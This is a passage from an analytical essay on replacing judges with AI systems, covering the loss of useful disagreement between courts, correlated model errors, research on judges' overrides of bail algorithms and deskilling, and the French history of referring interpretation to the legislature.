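Their main objection is that the justices can get most of this information elsewhere. Outside groups file about 800 briefs a term, covering 98% of Supreme Court cases, and academics and bloggers comment on the cases too. Judges have special knowledge of whether a rule is workable in a courtroom, but they know less about policing than police officers do and less about hiring than employers do.

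Evidence from practice is often poor, though it seems harder to replace. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether judges must check the reliability of an eyewitness identification whenever the circumstances were suggestive, even if the police had not arranged them. The majority feared that this would burden trial courts. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that four circuits already had such a rule and had seen no flood of claims. Coenen and Davis point out that she cited only the four decisions that adopted the rule and gave no count of the claims that followed. Even with good figures, it would be hard to attribute a difference in crime rates, for example, to one rule of evidence, because regions differ in so many other ways.

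Empirical research only modestly supports the case for percolation. Clark and Kastellec cite a finding that the justices tend to side with the majority of circuits. The justices might be learning from the circuits, or both might be responding to the same arguments. *Twelve sisters*, a study of 151 active splits in four areas of law, found little evidence that conflict helps courts learn. Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, tracked splits that arose between 2005 and 2013. The Supreme Court resolved a third of them, generally within three years, and the rest continued to produce lawsuits.

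Defenders of percolation can reply that some of the proposed substitutes depend on percolation that has already happened. Most of the 800 briefs arrive because the Court has agreed to hear a case, and somebody first had to notice that the question deserved an answer. Coenen and Davis accept in a footnote that lower courts can usefully signal which cases to take. Their argument is about whether percolation helps the justices reach a better answer once they have taken a case. It concerns the third of the four steps of legal change and leaves the first two largely unchallenged.

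Disagreement among lower courts matters more for routine claims than for the disputes that usually reach the US Supreme Court. Abortion restrictions and health insurance laws attract attention even without a circuit split, but an £85 parking charge doesn't. *Beavis* got special treatment partly because the authorities seemed to conflict. If a machine had decided every parking claim the same way, there would have been no conflicting decisions to point to.

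### Nine judges and nine copies

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how much a group can gain from independent opinions. Suppose nine judges consider a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from nine. Adding this up for five to nine judges gives about 73%, so the majority does better than any member. Nine copies of one model that is right 60% of the time all make the same mistakes, and their majority stays at 60%.

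Judges' errors are independent if, given the right answer, one judge's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Human judges' errors aren't independent, because judges attend similar law schools, cite the same precedents, and read each other's opinions. Clark and Kastellec assume independence in their model but warn that courts that follow each other can start an information cascade, in which later judges ignore their own views because earlier judges agreed. Lower courts may also be echoing the court above. After the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages in 2013, many lower courts read its opinion as a hint and struck down state bans. The justices had therefore helped create the consensus they could point to two years later.

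A simple way to allow for this is to assume that all nine judges follow a shared source on half of the questions and decide independently on the rest. The shared source is also right 60% of the time.

| Nine deciders, each right 60% of the time | Majority is right | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 73% | 99% |
| Shared source on half of the questions | 67% | 49% |
| Nine copies of one model | 60% | 0% |

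The last column matters more for legal development than the one before it, because a better model can make up the lost accuracy. A model that was right 90% of the time would easily beat the majority of nine independent judges, and the parties would be better off with it. But a higher court would get no warning of the model's mistakes, whereas at least one judge nearly always disagrees when the majority is wrong.

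Condorcet's result reverses when judges are wrong more often than right. If each of nine judges is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they all learned an outdated rule, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further. A higher court that simply counted votes would usually reach the wrong conclusion, although it could still learn from the minority's reasons.

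### How alike are language models?

Even if courts buy systems from different companies, the models may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The tests were not legal cases, so the figure for court decisions could be higher or lower, but courts would be unwise to assume that models from nine suppliers err independently.

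Computer scientists call widespread reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled firms that rank job applicants and proved that the firms can hire worse people overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own method. Part of the reason is that a good applicant whom one firm overlooks no longer gets a separate assessment from the next. Similarly, if every court runs the same system, a legal argument that fails in one court no longer gets a separate assessment in another.

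Models may also differ from judges in a consistent direction. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had used to test US federal judges. The experiment varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern found in the judges. Law students who took the same test resembled the model.

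On most views of judging this counts in the model's favour, since people shouldn't win because a judge likes them. But a judge who feels uneasy about a harsh result may look for a way around the precedent, and a higher court that sees a cluster of such decisions can learn that the rule is causing trouble. One experiment with one old model can't show that no model would do the same, and developers can give a model different instructions. But if most deployed systems follow precedent more faithfully than judges do, their decisions will be more consistent with the law and provide less evidence that it needs to change.

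### The same result to different observers

Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, offers a useful way to describe this loss. In computer science, two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and whether they are equivalent depends on which outputs someone observes. In Blass's example, a child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard in the morning can't tell whether a parent or a machine washed it, but the parent can.

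Suppose a human judge orders a motorist to pay a parking company £85 but adds that the precedent seems unfair to consumers and that a higher court should look at it. A machine deciding the same case orders the same payment and correctly explains that the precedent applies. The result is the same for the parking company, but only the human judge's decision would help an appeal judge looking for rules to reconsider.

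Blass argues that most work on automated judging looks only at outcomes and the reasoning behind them, and so misses effects on people outside the case. He sorts the possible losses and gains into four kinds: the information a process provides, its reasoning, its results, and how people can take part in it. A useful test of whether a difference matters legally is whether it could be grounds for an appeal. A judge's failure to express doubts about a correctly applied precedent is not. The loss of those doubts would therefore not show up in appeals, or in any evaluation that scores a machine by how often it matches human results.

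Volokh's test comes closer to capturing this because he would count the written opinion as part of the output. But his panel grades opinions one at a time. Ten opinions that all reach the same result could each earn top marks, and the panel would have no reason to notice that nobody had argued the other side.

American patent law is a partial test of what happens without regional disagreement. Congress created a single court of appeals, the Federal Circuit, that now hears nearly all patent appeals, and the law became more uniform. Critics say that it also became rigid and that interest groups captured it. Dreyfuss (2013), in *Percolation, Uniformity, and Coherent Adjudication*, concluded that without percolation "much can go awry". However, the court's specialised judges and their alleged sympathy for patent owners might explain some of these problems. The Federal Circuit's human judges can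 also write dissents, so a single machine would probably produce even less disagreement.

### Creating disagreement on purpose

If uniform machines remove the useful signal that disagreement provides, a court could try to restore it. The cheapest method is to run several independently built systems on every claim and send a person the cases in which they differ. If three systems were each wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together in only one case in 1,000. If half of each system's mistakes had a source shared by all three, they would be wrong together in about one case in 20, and a person who read only the disagreements would see none of those cases.

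Purchasing rules can help a little, for example by requiring the systems to use different underlying models. But if every developer trained its system for the same expert panel, as in the contest Volokh proposes, the winning systems might well become more alike.

Running one model many times costs even less. If the model allows a claim seven times out of ten, the case is probably close. But all ten answers come from the same training, so repeated runs mostly measure the model's uncertainty and are unlikely to catch a mistake it makes confidently.

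A court could learn more from systems deliberately given different instructions. One might read rules literally while another reads them by their purpose. They would disagree about Fuller's passenger who dozes off in the railway station, and a human would learn that the result depends on how one reads the rule. A third system might be told to argue that the precedent is wrong. But somebody has to choose these points of view in advance, whereas nobody planned the change in American judges' views before *Katz*, when they lost faith in the physical-entry rule as telephones became part of private life.

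### Machine dissents

Courts could also publish the losing answer and the reasons for it. Judges already do this when they dissent, and later courts sometimes adopt a dissent's reasoning. A machine could write a dissent in every case at almost no cost, which would help appeal judges see the other side of the argument.

A dissent is also informative because judges don't write one in every case. Dissenting takes effort and can annoy colleagues, so readers infer that the judge thought the point mattered. If the software produces a dissent in all 100,000 cases, readers learn nothing from the fact that one exists. It would be better to publish a minority answer only when separate systems disagreed or the second-best answer came close to winning, and to report how often this happened for each legal question. A rise from 2% to 15% over a few years would be worth investigating, though the cause could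 be a software update.

### Human trials chosen at random

Human judges could decide a random share of claims from the beginning. Unlike judges who rehear a machine's decisions, they would not know the machine's answer and could not be swayed by it. The machine could decide the same claims separately, without affecting the parties, so that researchers could compare the two sets of decisions. Choosing claims at random would also avoid the bias that comes from which disputes are appealed.

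Humans need to hear a large enough share of claims for open questions to reach judges who doubt the established answer. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 claims a year in the invented system raise the same open question. If humans hear 1% of claims, about ten of those 1,000 will reach a judge. If one judge in ten doubts the established answer, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten cases goes to a judge who doubts it. With a 3% share, about 30 cases reach judges and the chance falls to 4%. If a question arises only 20 times a year, humans would decide it less than once a year on average, even with a 3% share.

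The judges would also have to work separately. If they all used the same AI tool to summarise the file and draft the judgment, the court would be paying for human trials but getting judgments closer to copies than to independent decisions. Some trials would therefore have to be held without such tools, or with different ones.

A pool of judges with recent experience would make another substitute for percolation possible. Coenen and Davis suggest that the Supreme Court could take a case and then ask lower courts for their views on the legal question. This would be quicker and cheaper than waiting years for more lawsuits, and it would collect many opinions at once. They acknowledge that it could not show how different rules work in practice or test them against a variety of real disputes. It would also begin only after the Supreme Court had noticed the question.

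### Trying different rules in different places

Machines might show the effects of rules better than human courts do. A circuit split is a bad experiment because the regions differ in many other ways and nobody chose which region got which rule. With automated adjudication, a government could assign rules at random. For example, it might cap parking charges at £50 in half the country's car parks and at £85 in the rest for a year, then compare how many people overstay and how many spaces are free. The software would apply each cap exactly and record every result.

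This kind of manufactured disagreement could be more informative than natural disagreement, but only about consequences. The experiment might show that a lower charge leads to 5% more overstays, but not whether it is fair to charge a motorist £85 when the company has lost nothing. Judges who disagree about that are giving their own views of fairness, while a difference inserted by a programmer doesn't reflect anyone's view of fairness. Objections from the people affected may supply some evidence, but somebody still has to decide which objections are right.

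Random rules also treat similar people differently on purpose. Coenen and Davis compare experiments with legal rules to research on people who never agreed to take part, and they are particularly uneasy about criminal procedure. A £35 difference in a parking charge is much easier to defend than a difference in prison sentences or disability benefits. Even for parking, choosing the two caps changes the law, so a legislature or a court with the authority to set them should approve the experiment and decide when it ends.

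## Keeping human judges able to decide the reserved cases

Judges who hear a random share of claims need much the same qualities as those who read flagged files, answer referred questions or decide appeals. They must be skilled enough to see what the machine missed, attentive enough to look for it, and willing to decide differently.

### How judges respond to algorithmic advice

Most of the evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release someone before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program scored each arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, then recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge received this advice in about half the cases, chosen at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human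 Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used risk scores for more than a decade.

| Program's recommendation | Overridden in Wisconsin | Overridden in the mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (release) | 11% | 12% |
| Harsh (cash bail or detention) | 48% | Over half |
| All cases | 24% | 18% |

Judges in both places rejected about half of the harsh recommendations and few of the lenient ones. In Wisconsin, seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points.

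It is less clear whether overriding helps. The advice did not make the Wisconsin judge's decisions more accurate, but following the program every time would have been worse, because more people who would have caused no trouble would have faced cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm could not do worse by being harsher, as the Wisconsin program did.

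The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after learning that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

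Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and found that algorithmic advice has had modest effects at most, with little sign that judges rely on it too much. In one study of sentencing, its influence faded over time. This is reassuring, but most of the tools they covered add up points for a few facts such as age and criminal record. A judge may find it harder to reject a well-argued draft judgment. Bail is also unusual because researchers can check a prediction against what the defendant did next, whereas no later event shows in the same way whether a court should have overruled a precedent.

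### Rare errors and false alarms

Crootof expects that in courts combining humans and software, judges will sometimes accept a program's answer without checking it (overtrust) and sometimes ignore its good advice (undertrust).

People also miss rare errors when they work without a machine. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant the claimant's request for a default judgment after checking the papers. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year in debt cases, and its staff check each one against more than a dozen requirements in about four minutes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

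They then built an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the lines in the file that support its answer. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. The students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

One requirement is that the claimant prove who owned the debt at each stage. This proof was defective in six of 204 reviews, which is about as rare as the real flags in the earlier example, where only 3% of flagged cases raised a new question. Students found three of the six, with or without the assistant. To find those three, students working alone rejected about 25 files on this ground, and those with the assistant rejected about 14. Six defects are too few for a reliable rate, but the students missed half of them even though they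 had up to ten minutes per file and, unlike a judge looking for new legal questions, a checklist of what to look for.

People who receive a long run of false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem that hospitals call alert fatigue. A judge who stopped believing a novelty detector's flags would let the machine's answers stand in the flagged cases without examining them closely, just as a judge who trusted those answers too much would.

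People may supervise a machine less well when it is more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who used AI to assess job applicants. Those with a lower-quality system learned to work with it better and improved their performance, and this effect came from the more experienced recruiters. People and a machine may therefore do best together when the machine is less accurate, if a better one leads people to stop making an effort. But a court could hardly choose a worse machine on purpose, since the parties would bear the extra errors.

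It could instead plant test cases, much as airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons to keep screeners alert. If a court added 300 invented cases with new legal questions to the 5,150 flags in the earlier example, the share of flags that raise a new legal question would rise from 3% to about 8%. The court would also learn what proportion of the planted cases each judge caught. But someone has to invent the questions, so the test would be weakest at showing whether judges notice the kind nobody has thought of.

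Judges may also trust a machine too little and overrule it when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently made little use of it.

### What judges learn from routine cases

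In England, full-time judges have usually sat part-time first, often on small and ordinary cases. They learn how witnesses get things wrong, which arguments recur, and how a rule affects people who have never heard of it. In the dispute over Barry Beavis's parking charge, district judges asked for guidance because they kept hearing the same objections. A judge who received only the cases a machine flagged would see the objections but would not learn how often they arose or what an ordinary claim without them looked like.

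Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, described the same process among young lawyers in a speech reported in *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026). "You read 50 cases and gradually develop a sense of which cases matter," he said. They also draft notes for a senior colleague to criticise, and make bad points and learn why they are bad. A firm that gives this work to machines may become more productive this year but find in ten years that it has not produced any experts. Lord Sales thought judges faced the same problem, because their critical faculties would weaken if machines did their research, analysis and writing. Courts would then require a human to check every AI-written judgment while removing the training that teaches people how to do so.

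Briggs (2026), another Supreme Court justice, asked in *AI and Civil Justice* how well judges would develop or even keep their skills if they mainly reviewed a machine's drafts.

The bail judges show that experience alone does not guarantee skill. Their hearings generally last less than five minutes, and they normally decide before the hearing starts, so a judge may learn very little from a thousand hearings. The routine cases worth keeping for training are those in which a judge must listen to both sides, find the facts and give reasons.

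The Los Angeles assistant also depended on people who knew the work. Judges and court attorneys helped write the list of requirements it checks, and an attorney who specialises in default judgments helped design the students' training. If nobody did the reviews manually for ten years, it would be much harder to find someone who could update that list.

### Skill loss after automation

Nobody appears to have measured whether judges lose skill when machines take over their routine cases. The closest evidence comes from medicine and is mixed.

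Four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In a 2025 study, researchers compared 795 colonoscopies that experienced doctors there did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

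The study compared two periods, with no control group and no random choice of which patients were examined without AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the periods. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal from a single study rather than a demonstrated effect.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

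| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but it had no lasting effect on their skill, good or bad. Thirteen doctors is a small sample, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

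Neither study closely matches a judge's situation. The doctors still did every examination themselves, with or without help, whereas a judge whose small claims go to a machine stops hearing them altogether, which could cause a greater loss of skill. But legal reasoning may fade more slowly than the ability to spot a polyp on a moving screen, which is a quick visual task. Both studies also followed people who had already done many examinations themselves (at least 100 each in the Norwegian trial), so they cannot show what happens to someone who never does the routine work.

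### Authority to disagree

A skilled and attentive judge may still go along with the machine because disagreeing is risky. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would take if a released defendant committed a crime. The same incentive would discourage judges from departing from a machine's answer, since they would bear the blame alone if they turned out to be wrong.

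Re and Solow-Niederman predict that human judges will lose authority as automated judging spreads. One risk they identify is disillusionment with human judges. Crootof notes that they expect companies selling automated judging to draw attention to human judges' biases and inconsistencies. This criticism would be effective because much of it would be accurate. A judge who then rejected the answer a machine had given in 10,000 earlier cases would look inconsistent too, even if that answer rested on an outdated rule.

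Michaels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers*, argues that courts also draw authority from people outside them. Judges, lawyers, academics and others have strong reasons to keep up with the law and argue about it, and in the United States this community centers on the federal courts. Michaels suggests that the knowledge spread among them may be an important source of the courts' power to check the government and the legislature. With fewer human judges, fewer people would pay attention, and a government that ignored a ruling would have less to fear.

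The argument is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme offers some support. The welfare department continued the scheme despite hundreds of unpublished rulings against it, but sought outside legal advice after Terry Carney published an article. Legal aid lawyers brought the cases that ended the scheme.

Michaels was writing about replacing federal judges, whereas a design that keeps humans in the appeal courts would preserve part of this community. But many lawyers earn their living from ordinary disputes. If machines settle those without lawyers, fewer people will have a professional reason to read appeal court decisions. Briggs imagined a future in which only academics remain, with nobody but each other to talk to about the law. AI could also get more people involved in legal argument, since chatbots already help people without lawyers make their case.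 However, those people mostly want to win one case and have little reason to keep following the law afterwards.

### Training without AI, reserved cases and rotation

Lord Sales proposed that some lawyers should train without AI so that they can supervise it. Parts of legal education and professional development would require people to research, analyse, draft and reason for themselves. He expected fewer lawyers overall, with much heavier investment in a small "expert cadre", and thought the same might apply to judges. In the same speech he suggested that AI might decide welfare, planning or low-value civil disputes at first instance, subject to review by a human court.

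Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, instead emphasised working with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expects lawyers and judges to use AI in every part of their work. *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) reports that he urged law teachers to embrace this change and prepare students for it. A law school could teach students to reason unaided first and then to work with AI. But teaching people about AI is not enough to protect them from its mistakes. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

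Training exercises lack real parties with real money at stake, so courts could also keep a share of routine cases for human judges. The random trials that would restore disagreement between judges could serve this purpose too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans hear 3% of 100,000 claims a year. If a judge needs 150 ordinary cases a year to stay in practice, those 3,000 hearings would be enough for 20 judges. Nobody knows the right number, and if it is 500, the same hearings would be enough for only six.

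Rotation would spread this experience among more judges. A judge might spend part of the year on ordinary trials, part on flagged files and part on appeals. This would also limit the time anyone spends reading false alarms. For most of the nineteenth century, justices of the US Supreme Court spent much of each year travelling to sit in lower courts. They hated the journeys, but supporters said the practice kept the justices familiar with local law and ordinary disputes. Online hearings would remove the travel, but judges would still have less time for their other work.

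Courts could also have judges record a provisional view before reading the machine's answer. The answer then cannot shape that first view, and any disagreement between the two is visible. This takes longer than approving a draft, so it makes most sense for flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.

### More time for hard cases

Losing routine cases might instead be good for judges. According to Briggs, judges in Brazil make an average of nine decisions every working day. A judge with that workload has little time to ask whether a precedent still makes sense. Giving eight of the nine decisions to a machine might help the law develop more than practice on small claims would.

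Some evidence for this comes from Los Angeles. Worledge and colleagues report that several judges there are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit second-hand evidence, even though it would make manual review more expensive. They argue that an assistant could give courts the capacity to rethink such policies. A lack of staff time can evidently keep courts from changing the law, and automation could remove that obstacle.

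A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women was a more direct test of moving human effort to the difficult cases. An AI score helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The radiologists' workload fell by 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, as Sánchez recounts. But the radiologists and the software were looking for the same known disease, whereas a scoring system for legal cases would have to direct judges to questions that neither it nor they had seen before.

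Judges may not be able to spend the time they save on hard cases. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium claims as AI helps people draft them, and doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more judges. A government could use the savings to handle the new claims or to employ fewer judges. A legislature that wanted better decisions in hard cases would therefore need to protect the number of judges and the time they have for each case.

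The benefit would also come sooner than the drawback. Judges who gained extra time in 2027 would already have spent years on ordinary disputes and could apply that experience to the hard ones. Their replacements in the 2040s would have the same extra time but, unless a share of routine cases had been reserved for them, far less practice.

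## Leaving interpretation to the legislature

In one design, the judge or machine only applies the words of a statute, and the legislature answers every doubt about what they mean. Elected lawmakers would then make all changes in the law. Deciding a case is meant to take no judgment, so courts would not need experienced judges. Revolutionary France tried this with human judges, and the emperor Justinian and the kings of Prussia tried it in different forms, but all of them gave it up.

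### The référé législatif

Before 1789, the French regional high courts, called parlements, settled disputes, issued general rules for their regions, and could delay royal laws by refusing to register them. Most of their judges owned their posts and could sell them or leave them to their heirs. Tusseau (2017), in *Constitutional Council of France (Conseil constitutionnel)*, notes that these courts had invoked "fundamental laws" against the lawmaker, and that the revolutionaries feared judges would do so again. An act of August 1790 therefore barred judges from taking any part in legislative power.

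The French revolutionaries thought interpreting the law was part of the power to make it. The Spanish constitutional scholar Blanco Valdés quotes Nicolas Bergasse, a monarchist deputy, who told the National Assembly in 1789 that judges must not have the dangerous privilege of interpreting the law. Robespierre argued that if anyone but the legislator could interpret laws, that person would end up altering them. Most deputies pictured judging as a syllogism, in which the statute supplies a rule, the evidence supplies the facts, and the result follows. They thought only the legislature could clarify an unclear rule.

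Courts consulted the legislature through a procedure called the *référé législatif*, or reference to the legislature. The act of August 1790 created an optional form of it, telling courts to write to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one.

A decree that November added a compulsory form. It also set up the Tribunal de cassation, a national court that could annul a judgment for contradicting the text of the law but could not decide the case itself. Le Chapelier, in *Décret d’ensemble sur l’organisation du tribunal de cassation*, read out the final text, under which a dispute could go through these steps:

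1. A court gives a final judgment, and the Tribunal annuls it.
2. A second court hears the legal arguments again and reaches the same result, and the Tribunal annuls that judgment too.
3. A third court agrees with the first two.
4. The Tribunal may not consider the question again until the legislature has passed a decree declaring what the law means and the king has approved it.
5. The Tribunal follows the decree.

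The legislature had to answer only when three courts in a row had disagreed with the Tribunal. Small claims could never reach that point, because nobody could ask the Tribunal to annul a final decision by a justice of the peace. But the decree also required eight of the Tribunal's members to appear before the legislature every year with a list of its judgments, a summary of each case, and the text of the law each judgment was based on. The legislature could have used the list to spot troublesome laws without waiting for a deadlock.

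The Constitution of 1795 made references easier to trigger. A question now went to the legislature after a single annulment if someone challenged the second court's judgment on the same grounds.

An inheritance law of January 1794 shows how much work one statute could create. It ordered more equal shares among heirs and applied to deaths since July 1789, which upset estates that families had already divided. Within about two months, the legislature had to pass a decree answering dozens of numbered questions about it. The Tribunal later sent a reference on several of the law's articles, and a special commission studied it. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, the commission's report, is 39 pages long. In other cases, the legislature declined to answer and moved on to its next business.

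### Portalis and Article 4

In 1800 Napoleon's government appointed four lawyers to draft a civil code. The most influential was Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis. *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, by Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues, presented the draft in January 1801 and explained why judges had to interpret it.

The "Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code" reported that French courts had been referring litigants to the legislature whenever they found the law missing or unclear, and that the Tribunal de cassation regarded this as a denial of justice. Better drafting would not solve the problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything. Once a code is finished, "thousands of unexpected questions present themselves to the magistrate", since the text stays the same while people keep changing what they do.

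Portalis and colleagues made an exception for criminal law. If no law forbids what someone did, the state has no case and the judge can let the person go. But if two people claim the same field in a civil dispute, a judge who refuses to decide leaves them to fight over it. A machine would have the same difficulty. A programmer could tell it to dismiss every civil claim when the law is unclear, but that would itself be a rule favouring defendants. In Barry Beavis's case, it would have abolished the £85 parking charge.

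They also thought lawmakers would make poor judges. Lawmakers who intervene in a heated private quarrel are as likely as a court to make a mistake, and nobody can overturn their decision or prosecute them for abusing their power. People would suspect that a law passed to settle one dispute favoured one side, and it would always be retroactive, because the parties had acted before it existed. The parties would also face disastrous delays.

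Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804 adopted this view. A judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can face prosecution for denial of justice. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide cases. A French judge therefore has to fill a gap in the law, but only for the parties to the case.

A machine would have trouble obeying both articles. If it stopped at every doubtful word, it would violate Article 4. If it chose a meaning itself, it would apply that meaning in every later claim, in practice making the kind of general rule that Article 5 forbids.

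### The end of compulsory references

Article 4 ended the optional reference, but France still needed a way to break deadlocks between the Tribunal, which became the Cour de cassation in 1804, and the lower courts. France did not settle on one until 1837.

| Year | What happened if lower courts kept disagreeing | Who settled the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | Reference after two annulments and a third contrary judgment | Legislature, with royal approval |
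| 1795 | Reference after one annulment and a second challenge | Legislature |
| 1807 | Interpretation after two annulments and a third challenge | Napoleon's government, by regulation |
| 1828 | Third court decided the case, and the government then proposed a law | Legislature, for later cases |
| 1837 | Third court had to follow the Cour de cassation | Cour de cassation |

The law of 1807 moved the power to settle disputed interpretations from the legislature to the emperor and his advisers. The law of 1828 avoided retroactive legislation, but it let someone win a case on a reading of the law that the Cour de cassation, the country's top court, had rejected twice. Since 1837 that court has made the final decision in such conflicts, although the legislature can still change the law for the future.

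Belgium, which had been under French rule in 1807, kept legislative interpretation for longer. On one question, the Belgian top court and the appeal courts disagreed about whether bankrupts lost control of their property from the date a court gave for the start of the bankruptcy, which could be earlier than its judgment. Parliament sided with the appeal courts in a law of July 1846, eight years after the top court's ruling, and many people's affairs remained uncertain in the meantime. In 1865 Belgium gave the work of interpretation to judges too. Under the bill in the Chambre des Représentants' *Interprétation des lois*, a second challenge on the same grounds went to all the chambers of the top court sitting together.

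### Justinian and the Prussian law commission

In 533 Justinian published the Digest, a selection from the writings of Roman jurists. He banned commentaries on it, allowing little more than literal translation into Greek, and ordered judges to send any ambiguity to the emperor, the only person entitled to make or interpret laws. Teachers of law wrote explanatory works anyway. In 543 Justinian told judges to stop sending him questions in the middle of cases and to decide for themselves. The losing party could then appeal.

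Frederick the Great of Prussia wanted a code so complete that judges would not need to interpret it. The General State Laws, which took effect in 1794 after his death, ran to more than 19,000 sections. A judge who was unsure what a section meant had to ask a law commission and base the judgment on its reply.

Unlike the French rule, the Prussian rule required judges to put the question without naming the parties, so the commission was less able to favour anyone. Even so, the king stopped requiring judges to ask such questions in 1798. From then on, judges decided doubtful cases themselves and reported the obscure provision to the head of the justice department, who could have it changed for future cases.

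### Which problems machines would share

These systems failed for several reasons, and machines would help with only some of them.

Machines might make the volume of referrals easier to manage. French courts wrote to the legislature separately, but a single system could combine similar claims into one question, as it could in a referral to a higher court. However, a machine strictly instructed never to interpret would keep having to refer questions, since even "vehicle" needs interpretation sooner or later. The compulsory referral of 1790 would never be triggered, because it relied on lower courts disagreeing with the top court, and copies of one program would never disagree.

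Claims would still be delayed while legislators studied the question and voted. At ParkingEye's estimated rate of filing, a wait as long as the Belgian one would leave about 830,000 claims undecided.

Retroactive law can be avoided if the machine decides the case under its best reading and the legislature changes the rule only for later cases, as in Prussia after 1798. But then the person who raised the problem gets nothing from the change. Few people would pay a lawyer to argue for a rule that would help only other people, so the legislature would hear about fewer problems.

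The risk that politicians will favour one side is harder to remove. Even if a machine left out the parties' names, as Prussian judges did, and described a whole group of claims instead of one quarrel, politicians would still know that a question about parking charges affects parking companies, which can afford lobbyists. The risk would be greater if the government were a party to the dispute. In the Robodebt dispute, a government with a parliamentary majority could have answered the legal question in its own favour. Referring the question to a higher court at least sends it to people who don't owe or claim the money.

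### Kieffaber's "Judge.AI"

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), Kieffaber imagines a bold version of this design. In a new democracy in 2030, human legislators write all the law and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies it. Citizens can describe something they plan to do, and the model tells them whether it is legal. If they do exactly what they described and the state prosecutes them, the model will give the same answer in court. There is no case law, and anyone who dislikes an answer has to ask the legislature to amend the statute.

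Kieffaber addresses textualists, who believe judges should follow the words of a statute rather than its purpose or the results the judges would prefer. The usual reasons for this view include democracy and the legitimacy of courts, and Kieffaber argues that each one reduces to predictability, meaning that people should be able to know the law before they act.

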